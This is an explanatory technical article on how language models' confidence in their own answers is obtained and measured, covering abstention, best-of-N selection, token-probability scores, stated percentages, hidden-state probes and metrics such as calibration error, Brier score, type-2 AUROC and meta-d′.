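# Language models' confidence in their own answers: abstention, best-of-N selection and the limits of self-assessment

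## What a model's self-assessment is used for

A large language model answers a question by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The same model can also produce a confidence score for its answer, a number that should rise with the chance that the answer is right. Researchers call this self-assessment. It is appealing because it requires neither a known correct answer, which is unavailable when a user asks a real question, nor a second model trained to check the first.

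*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) gives the example question "What is 48213 × 87?" with four options, of which 4194531 is correct. In a test, the experimenter compares the model's choice with the answer key and records a correctness label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The model provides the confidence score. In that study, a prompt asks for its "percentage chance to be right on this question", and the model might reply 70%. Experiments on self-assessment collect many such pairs of scores and labels. Once the system is in use, only the scores are available.

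A model's answer is partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can diverge at an early token and end in different answers. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most likely token. Runs are almost identical when temperature is near zero, and answers vary more as it rises. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found that accuracy fell as temperature rose in all four open-weight models it examined.

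### Two decisions

An operator can use the score to decide whether to release an answer. Usually, the system gives the user any answer that scores above a threshold and abstains on the other questions, for example by saying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. This is called selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If 600 of 1,000 answers score above the threshold and 30 of those are wrong, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 5%.

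Judging a 5% error rate after abstention requires knowing how often the model erred when it answered every question. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Gemma-2 reached high accuracy after abstention mainly because it was already accurate without it, while the less accurate Mistral gained the most from using its own confidence to decide when to abstain.

The other decision is which of several answers to release when the system has drawn N samples for one question. Best-of-N returns the sample with the highest score. Majority vote ignores the scores and returns the most common answer. A weighted vote adds up the scores behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which these rules disagree. Four of five samples share the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the fifth is right and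 scores 2, so best-of-N returns the right answer and both votes return the wrong one.

| Rule | Tally | Answer returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 4 votes to 1 | wrong |
| Weighted vote | 4 points to 2 | wrong |
| Best-of-5 | a score of 2 beats a score of 1 | right |

Here the right answer scores higher than every wrong one, but the weighted vote still fails. Zhou and colleagues use the case to warn against judging a score by the accuracy of a weighted vote.

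A selection rule cannot find a right answer if none of the N samples is right, so its accuracy cannot exceed pass@N, the share of questions on which at least one of N samples is right. Computing pass@N requires an answer key, so it is a measure for experimenters. If each sample on a question is right with probability p, independently of the others, at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines pass@N as the average of this probability over questions. With p = 0.2 on every question, pass@10 is 89%. A model that is right 40% of the time on half the questions and never on the other half has the same single-sample accuracy of 20%, but its pass@10 is just under 50%. Single-sample accuracy alone therefore does not determine the highest accuracy a selection rule can reach.

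*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) defines a "deployed gap" as pass@N minus the accuracy of the answers the system returns. Suppose pass@N is 80%, majority vote gets 60% and best-of-N gets 65%. The gap is then 20 points for majority vote and 15 points for best-of-N, which is a quarter smaller.

Both that paper and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) use "coverage" for the chance that at least one sample is right, which is also called pass@N. In work on abstention, coverage means the share of questions answered, and the word has that meaning from here on.

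### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the test as whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their absolute values.

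A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated. Its scores do not show which answers are wrong, however, because right and wrong answers get the same score. An operator who releases only answers above a confidence threshold would release all of them at a threshold of 85% and none at 95%. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes a similar case in people, where a participant who correctly believes she got 75% of a memory test right counts as calibrated, even though she may not know which answers she got wrong.

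*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a measurement guide for psychologists, describes the opposite case. Someone taking a general-knowledge test gives 90% confidence to each of her right answers and 80% to each of her wrong ones. Her confidence averages 86%, but she gets only 60% of the answers right, so her calibration is poor. Yet she is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, so discarding answers below 85% confidence would remove all her errors.

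Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With some answers marked right or wrong, an engineer can change the test-taker's 90% to 100% and her 80% to 0%, which makes the numbers accurate. This doesn't help the model that always reports 90%, because it has only one value to change. Psychologists usually use "bias" for a fault of calibration and "sensitivity" for discrimination.

### Ranking questions and ranking answers

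Abstention uses a confidence score to compare answers to different questions, for example to decide whether the answer to question 12 is safer to release than the answer to question 47. Best-of-N selection uses the score to compare several answers to the same question. A score can discriminate between correct and incorrect answers across questions without doing so within a question, and vice versa.

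*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show that a perfectly calibrated confidence score can help a model abstain without helping it choose among answers to the same question. A model gets "easy" questions right 95% of the time and "hard" ones 5% of the time, and it scores every answer 0.95 or 0.05 accordingly. If half the questions are easy, its error rate without abstention is 50%. Abstaining when the score is below 0.5 leaves only the easy questions and cuts the error rate to 5%. In best-of-10 selection, however, all ten samples for a question get the same score, because the score depends only on the question's difficulty. Selecting by score is then no better than picking at random, and accuracy stays at 50%, even though at least one of the ten samples is correct on about 70% of questions (pass@10).

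A statistic that pools answers from different questions can hide a score's failure to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A common example is type-2 AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the score carries no information. Zhou and colleagues give an example of two questions with ten answers each. On one question, nine answers are right and all ten score 1. On the other, one answer is right and all ten score 0. Pooling gives ten right and ten wrong answers, which form 100 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 81 pairs, the same in 18 and lower in one, so the AUROC is 0.9. Within either question, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might well expect best-of-N selection to work, but on these questions it would do no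 better than choosing an answer at random.

Some scores have this limitation by construction. The percentage prompt quoted earlier asks for the model's chance of being right before the model has given an answer, so the number cannot distinguish between sampled answers to the same question. Other signals incidentally reflect the question's difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that longer solutions, and answers that change when someone rewords the question, are associated with questions that many models get wrong. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) suggests checking for this effect by comparing right and wrong attempts only where the questions are equally difficult. Most real scores have a milder form of the limitation than the thought experiment. In all five reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues tested, scores computed from token probabilities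 were better at ranking questions than at ranking answers to one question.

Conversely, a score can work for best-of-N selection but fail for abstention. Suppose a score gives right answers 0.5 and wrong answers 0.4 on easy questions, and 0.9 and 0.8 on hard ones. Best-of-N would return a right answer whenever the samples contained one, but a threshold of 0.6 would release only answers to hard questions, 95% of them wrong. A milder version of this problem occurs in the weighted vote of Taubenfeld and colleagues, which rescales the scores to sum to one within each question. This suits a vote, but it makes the average score identical on every question, easy or hard.

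Other uses of confidence also depend on one of these two kinds of discrimination. Sending a hard question to a stronger model, or drawing extra samples for it, requires across-question discrimination. Weighting votes by confidence and training a model by rewarding the more confident of its answers to a question both require within-question discrimination.

### What "metacognition" means

Many papers group all of this under metacognition, a term from psychology. *Metacognitive deficits in major depressive disorder* traces the concept to John Flavell in 1979 and describes it as a person's awareness of their own cognitive processes. Work on language models borrows a later framework from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990). They divide cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to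 the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which changes what the object level does. They compare monitoring and control to listening and speaking through a telephone handset.

A student revising for an exam monitors how well she knows an item and uses that assessment to decide whether to keep studying it. The assessment can be inaccurate and still guide her decision. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people studied each item until they felt sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49% of the items.

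For a language model, answering is the object-level task, the confidence score is monitoring, and withholding or selecting an answer is control. Often, ordinary code outside the model handles control by comparing the score with a threshold. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) instead tests whether the model itself chooses to keep or withdraw its answer, and treats answering and monitoring as separate capacities.

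*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no clear definition of metacognition for language models, and many papers that apply the word to any prompt telling a model to reflect and revise. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) sets a stricter test than most. The model must assess its ability without exercising it, so working out the problem before stating a confidence does not qualify. For abstention and best-of-N, the relevant sense is how well a model's confidence tracks whether its own answers are right, however that confidence arises. This is narrower than the survey's sense and more permissive than Moran and Whiting's.

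Metacognition in this sense does not imply inner awareness. Even in people, inferring awareness from metacognition is unreliable, and Fleming and Lau describe how it can fail in both directions. Someone who hallucinates a target will be confident and wrong, which counts as poor discrimination despite a vivid conscious experience. Some patients with blindsight, who respond to things they do not report seeing, may have hunches that separate their right responses from their wrong ones better than chance, without any visual experience. A model's confidence score should be treated as Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds, as a reading from an imperfect instrument whose distortions the researcher has to work out.

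### Four readings of "best-of-N improves metacognition"

Best-of-N selection uses a model's confidence to choose among its answers, but more accurate answers don't show that the procedure improves metacognition. If the returned answers are right more often than single samples, the confidence score must have some within-question discrimination. The score already had that discrimination before anyone drew the extra samples, and best-of-N only uses it.

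Best-of-N selection can return better answers without making their scores better at ranking them across questions, so an operator who then abstains on the doubtful ones may not make fewer errors at the same coverage. Suppose that on 80% of questions, three samples in four are right and score 0.8, while the fourth is a slip that scores 0.3. On the other 20%, every sample makes the same mistake and scores 0.9. Single samples are right 60% of the time, and best-of-10 raises that to 80% by discarding nearly all the slips. Before selection, a threshold could catch half of the wrong answers because they scored below the right ones, but afterwards every wrong answer scores above every right one.

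The claim might also concern calibration, meaning that returned answers with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. There is some reason to expect selection to harm calibration, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate. Confidence then exceeds accuracy, which is called selection-induced overconfidence.

Best-of-N selection cannot make a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because drawing samples and choosing among them leaves the model's weights unchanged. The whole system of model, sampler and selection rule may still discriminate better than the model alone. Changing the model itself takes training, such as the fine-tuning that raised type-2 AUROC to about 0.75 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026). However, type-2 AUROC also depends on how well the model does the task, so a model that has only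 become better at answering can appear better at judging its answers.

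## Obtaining a confidence score from a model

An operator can obtain several confidence scores for the same answer from a language model. The scores differ in how much computation and how much access to the model they require. Some require only the text the model returns, while others require its token probabilities or its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer.

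| Score | What the operator must see | Extra work per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summed or averaged log-probability | probability of each answer token | none |
| Margin at the answer token | probabilities of the two leading tokens | none |
| Self-certainty | probabilities of the whole vocabulary | none |
| P(True) | probabilities of two tokens | a second prompt |
| Stated percentage | text only | a few more tokens |
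| Probe | hidden states | very little, once trained on marked answers |
| Agreement among samples | text only | several more answers |

Access to a model often determines which method can be used. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of withholding doubtful answers, but could use token probabilities only with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, because the interfaces to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not support that method.

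### The probability of the answer

Each token of an answer has a probability, given the question and the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Software usually adds their logarithms instead, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to handle. For an answer of T tokens y₁ to y_T to a question x:

summed score = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

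*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that longer outputs get lower probabilities because every extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. The usual remedy is to divide the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens, T. Exponentiating this average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity, a common measure of language models, is one divided by that mean, so ranking answers from lowest to highest perplexity is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest mean.

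Suppose someone asks a model which Australian state Albury is in. The model assigns probability 0.45 to "Victoria", which is a single token in this example, and 0.40 to "New". After "New", it assigns 0.95 to "South", then 0.99 to "Wales".

| Answer | Token probabilities | Summed score | Averaged score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victoria | 0.45 | −0.80 (0.45) | −0.80 (0.45) |
| New South Wales | 0.40, 0.95, 0.99 | −0.98 (0.38) | −0.33 (0.72) |

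The sum ranks Victoria first, while the average ranks New South Wales first. Albury is in New South Wales, so the average gives the right answer, but only because "South" and "Wales" are easy to predict after "New". If the question were about Wodonga, the Victorian town across the river, and the probabilities were the same, the average would give the wrong answer.

*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) tests a compromise that Google researchers devised for machine translation, which divides the sum of the log-probabilities by ((5 + T)/6)^0.6, where T is the number of tokens. New South Wales then scores −0.82 and Victoria −0.80, a near tie. The paper also suggests dropping forced tokens, where the model has only one option. If the answer must be an Australian state, "New" can only be followed by "South" and "Wales". Dropping those two tokens leaves one per answer,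 with probabilities of 0.40 for "New" and 0.45 for "Victoria", so length no longer affects the comparison.

In practice, averaging doesn't remove the effect of length either. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) measured the effect in Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and school mathematics. Confidence fell with length under the summed score and rose under the averaged one. The quality of the translations barely changed with length, so on that task the trend was a flaw in the scores. In mathematics, longer solutions were more often wrong, so removing the whole trend would discard useful information. The paper's correction fits a straight line to the scores against length and subtracts it. Where quality depends on length, it uses examples marked for quality to add that part of the trend back. The correction improved the ranking of outputs on models of 8 and 9 billion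 parameters.

An average also counts every token equally. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) notes that one unusual word can lower the score of an otherwise predictable answer. A weighted average can reduce this effect. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls length averaging a heuristic and describes TokenSAR, a method that gives more weight to a token if removing it changes the meaning of the answer.

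No method of weighting tokens solves the problem that the same answer can be phrased in different ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". These are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them. A low score can therefore reflect either low confidence in the answer or just the many ways to phrase it.

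### The margin at the answer token

When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, length and paraphrase don't affect the confidence score. The margin is then the log-probability of the most likely token minus that of the runner-up. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 give a margin of 0.12, close to a toss-up, while 0.90 and 0.05 give 2.89. The margin also equals the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw numbers a model computes before converting them to probabilities, because taking log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every logit.

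If the options are longer than one token, *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* arranges them in a tree. At each fork it rescales the probabilities of the branches to sum to one, then multiplies the rescaled probabilities along the path to each option. With Victoria and New South Wales as the only options, the tree has one fork, and the rescaled probabilities are 0.53 and 0.47.

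Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, assigned well-calibrated probabilities to lettered answer options. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved questions. But these probabilities only compare the options with each other, so a wide margin can mean that one bad option looked better than the rest. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

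A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has usually stated its conclusion by the time it reaches the answer token. That token then mostly repeats the conclusion, so its margin over the alternatives can be wide even when the reasoning was poor.

### Self-certainty

Self-certainty uses the probabilities of all the tokens that the model could have produced, including those it did not choose. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed it on the reasoning that an unsure model spreads its probability over many tokens. At each step the score measures how far the distribution diverges from a uniform one, in which all V tokens of the vocabulary are equally likely. It then averages over the n tokens of the response:

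self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × P(j | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

Here i runs over the positions in the response and j over the vocabulary. The score is zero for a uniform distribution and has no upper limit.

Kang and colleagues drew 64 responses from Llama 3.1 8B for each of a set of competition mathematics problems. Correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. Perplexity separated them less clearly, and it favoured responses that never reached an answer.

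The formula gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so the score depends heavily on how close to zero the smallest probabilities are. In a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.098, 0.001 and 0.001 give a higher score, 2.67, even though the most likely token has a lower probability. Kang and colleagues designed the measure for best-of-N selection, but warn that samples with spuriously high scores can distort the selection.

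### P(True)

The scores above come from the act of answering. For P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, the model judges a finished answer. A second prompt repeats the question, presents the answer as a "Proposed Answer", offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with the words "The proposed answer is:". The score comes from the logits z of the two options:

P(True) = exp(z_True) / (exp(z_True) + exp(z_False))

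The confidence score is the difference between the "True" and "False" logits at the answer token of a new question, converted to a number between 0 and 1. Equal logits give 50%, and a "True" logit that is higher by 2 gives 88%.

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right from wrong answers. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and mathematics than for short factual answers.

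The typical fault of P(True) is that a model tends to find its own answers plausible. Kadavath and colleagues saw signs of this when models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones if the answers came from smaller models. A model's own answers are likely to be near the limit of what it can judge, since it would less often make a mistake that it could easily recognise.

Most of these experiments used models trained only to predict text. Commercial assistants are trained further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people prefer. In a brief test, Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF left a model's probabilities badly calibrated, and that recomputing them at a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration on three sets of questions.

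### Stated percentages

An operator who cannot see a model's token probabilities can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) argued for this approach with RLHF-trained models in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.068, against 0.140 for the model's own probabilities. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, lowered ECE further on science questions, from 0.234 to 0.065.

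The experiment did not directly compare stated confidence with token probability, though later readers have often taken it to show that stated confidence is better. Token probabilities were unavailable for several of the models, so Tian and colleagues drew ten answers per question and counted how often the most common one appeared. Stated percentages beat this measure of agreement, mainly in calibration. The paper measures ranking by the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. With stated percentages, ChatGPT's area rose from 0.869 to 0.879 on trivia but fell from 0.752 to 0.744 on science questions, and Claude 1's fell from 0.915 to 0.839 on trivia. Stated percentages ranked answers clearly better for most models only on questions built around popular misconceptions.

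Stated percentages also take few distinct values. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly chose multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and suggested that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. Newer models still favor a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

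Gemini gave a confidence score of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. An operator could not use this score to release only the safest half of the answers, because more than half share the top score. It is less certain how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Dai and Wang report a type-2 AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini and an overall accuracy of 78%. If all the answers came from a single pool, an accuracy of 79% at the top score would limit the AUROC to about 0.57. The published figures are averages over three datasets, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

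Confidence ratings were slightly more informative on a coarser scale. Dai and Wang measured how much of the information available for the task the ratings captured, with 1 meaning all of it. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised this measure from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.71 to 0.79 for Llama 3 8B. Restricting ratings to 60–100 did not spread them out, because the models stayed near the top of the range.

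Small instruction-tuned models often state high confidence almost regardless of the question. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that average stated confidence was 88% in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and below 70% in the versions without that tuning. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, describes tests in which stated confidence separated right from wrong answers little better than chance. The entropy of the token distribution, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, did substantially better.

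A confidence score can still be useful when its values bunch together. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, observed that Mistral Medium used essentially two points of a five-point scale. They noted that this is compatible with discriminating well between correct and incorrect answers, as with the test-taker who used only 90% and 80%.

### Ratings other than confidence

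The word "confidence" may be part of the problem. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales: confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. It took the list from appraisal theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people evaluate situations, and reversed the effort scale so that low effort predicted success.

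Effort and ability predicted success better than confidence for most models. The table shows the average gain in type-2 AUROC, in percentage points, when the best of the seven ratings replaces confidence.

| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proprietary | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Open | 8.4 | 8.9 |

These gains are larger than an operator could expect from asking about effort alone. The best rating varied by model, and choosing it after seeing the results favours whichever rating happened to do well on those questions. Effort was most often the best rating, especially on reasoning tasks. Confidence and ability were best more often on tasks that required recalling a fact, which makes sense because a model can recall a wrong fact as easily as a right one.

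A plain average of the ratings predicted success worse than confidence alone. Classifiers trained to combine the ratings did better than confidence alone, by 3 to 17 points depending on the method and the group of models, but training them requires an answer key.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort ratings still predicted success after controlling for prompt length, response length and an outside rating of difficulty, so the ratings reflect more than how long or hard a question looks. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, so the ratings depend partly on the model. These results don't show that a model observes its own effort, but they do show that asking a different question can elicit information that the confidence rating leaves out, without more computation.

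### How a model computes its stated confidence

A model could work out its confidence when a prompt asks for it, or it could assess the answer while writing it and retrieve that assessment later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on the open-weight Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions without writing out its reasoning. The paper focused on the line break right after the answer. A model reads from left to right, so its hidden state there cannot depend on a request for a rating that comes later in the prompt.

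When the researchers added a pattern typical of high confidence to the hidden state at the line break, the rating rose, and when they added one typical of low confidence, it fell. The same change one token later had no effect. They also copied the line-break state from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell even though the question and the answer stayed the same, so the state at the line break carries information about confidence as well as the content of the answer.

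Next, the researchers cut the links through which the model reads earlier tokens. Cutting the link from the position where the model states its rating to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of trials. Cutting the links from the rating position to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than in a control condition. Cutting the link from the line break to the answer changed it in about 20%, and the effect occurred at earlier layers. The evidence therefore favours retrieval, in which the model gathers an assessment from the answer, stores it at the line break, and reads it when prompted for a rating. Each intervention had only a partial effect, so other routes probably contribute.

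The stored assessment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on log-probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. But the extra information did not make stated confidence more accurate. In the same model, its type-2 AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer.

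Miao and Ungar looked in the hidden state for information about accuracy that a model's confidence rating leaves out. They had models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, and trained a linear formula to predict the share of right answers from the hidden state. For Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second formula predicted the percentage the model gave when asked to state its confidence without answering. The weights of the two formulas pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

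Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to express it. The near-right angle between the accuracy and confidence directions is weak evidence for this on its own. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and formulas with perpendicular weights can still give correlated outputs if their inputs are correlated. The researchers' intervention is stronger evidence. Pushing the hidden state along the confidence direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%. When they estimated the model's accuracy from its hidden state and steered its stated confidence to match, calibration error fell by a factor of four to seven.

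A model's stated confidence can leave out information in its hidden state, because the model has to reduce thousands of numbers to a single rating. Ordinary training rewards text that people are likely to write or prefer, and a rating of 90% can meet that standard without using everything the model has computed about the answer.

### Probes

A probe reads the hidden state directly. It is a small classifier, often no more than a weighted sum:

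confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, w is the weights, and b is a constant. An engineer collects answers, marks each one right or wrong, and fits w and b to predict the marks, without changing the language model itself.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", was an early method similar to a probe. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to a model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They also retrained the rest of the model, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe. After training on trivia, the 52-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. Probes also typically do worse on questions unlike those they were trained on.

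Recent probes have often done better than stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a probe on trivia questions and compared it with the confidence percentages stated by two reasoning models. The probe had better calibration and discrimination, and it worked best on hidden states from about 60–65% of the way through the layers. It was weaker on two other sets of factual questions, including SimpleQA, on which the models were least often right. Hidden states also helped predict whether agents, which take many steps to complete a task, would succeed. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), a score based on hidden states beat the scores based on the agents' outputs in all nine combinations of model and environment, and token probability gave the weakest discrimination.

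A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence without ranking answers any better. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that predicts events in the news. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. A probe of its hidden states cut ECE from 0.093 to 0.044, but the probe's type-2 AUROC was 0.756, against 0.758 for the stated confidence. The probe would therefore have given an operator almost no help in choosing which forecasts to withhold on these questions, and rescaling the stated percentages could have corrected the overconfidence without it.

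Where a probe reads the hidden states also limits its use. Miao and Ungar used hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their score, like a percentage requested before the answer, could help with abstention but not with best-of-N selection, where a probe has to read the state after the answer.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) examined models whose chain of intermediate results contained a corrupted value. Probes detected the corruption, but the models' stated confidence depended on whether the final output looked plausible. The paper stresses that reading a model's state accurately is not the same as predicting its behaviour.

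Agreement, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, takes the most compute because the model must answer every question several times. Its calibration error alone would not justify the extra compute. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted before the experiment that agreement would be best calibrated, followed by an internal score and then stated confidence. The three had expected calibration errors of 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, which are too close to rank. The pooled figures also covered a different set of questions for each score. However, agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy differed much more between its high-confidence and low-confidence answers.

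## Testing whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones

Several measures compare a model's confidence scores with the correctness of its answers, and they can give conflicting results on the same data. These ten invented answers show how.

| Score | .95 | .90 | .85 | .80 | .75 | .70 | .60 | .50 | .40 | .30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

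### Calibration error, Brier score and type-2 AUROC

The formula for expected calibration error (ECE), with n_b of the N answers in score group b, is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average score in b|

With five groups, each 0.2 wide, the scores in the top group run from 0.80 to 0.95 and average 0.875. Three of its four answers are right, so the gap is 0.125. The gaps in the next three groups are 0.017, 0.05 and 0.30, and the weighted average of all four gaps, the ECE, is 0.095. With ten groups, each 0.1 wide, the same answers have an ECE of 0.315. Each group then holds one or two answers, and the accuracy of a group with one answer can only be 0% or 100%. An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of groups and the number of answers.

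The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between each score s and its mark y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and the ten answers get 0.169. More than a third of that comes from the wrong answer given a confidence of 0.80. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.60, the true accuracy, would produce 0.24, so the confidence scores carry some information. But the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. Halving all ten confidence scores leaves their order unchanged but raises the Brier score to 0.26, which is worse than giving every answer 0.60. The Brier score also depends on how easy the questions are. The earlier model that always reports 90%, and is right 90% of the time, gets 0.09, which is better than the ten answers.

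Type-2 AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher score. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all does not change it. Six right and four wrong answers form 24 such pairs. Three right answers score above the wrong answer at .80, five above the one at .60, and all six above those at .40 and .30. The right answer therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

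The name comes from a curve that plots the share of right answers scoring above each possible threshold against the share of wrong answers scoring above it. A threshold of .70 keeps five of the six right answers and one of the four wrong ones. The area under the curve is again 0.83. Psychologists use "type 2" for the task of judging one's own answers and "type 1" for the task of giving them.

### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

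Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study how people detect faint signals, explains why type-2 AUROC depends on how well a model does the task. Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In the theory, each sentence produces an internal value, drawn from one bell curve if the sentence is negative and from another, further to the right, if it is positive. The model answers "positive" if the value exceeds some criterion. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"):

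d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, the difference between the two z values is 1 − (−1) = 2.

A value far from the criterion is better evidence than a value close to it, so an ideal observer would report more confidence as the distance grows. If this observer favours neither answer and has a d′ of 1, it is right 69% of the time and its type-2 AUROC is 0.66. With a d′ of 3, it is right 93% of the time and its AUROC is 0.90. It uses all its evidence in both cases, so the whole difference in AUROC comes from the task.

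Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings the model gave. Software finds it by searching for the value under which those ratings are most likely. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower value means they reflect only part of it.

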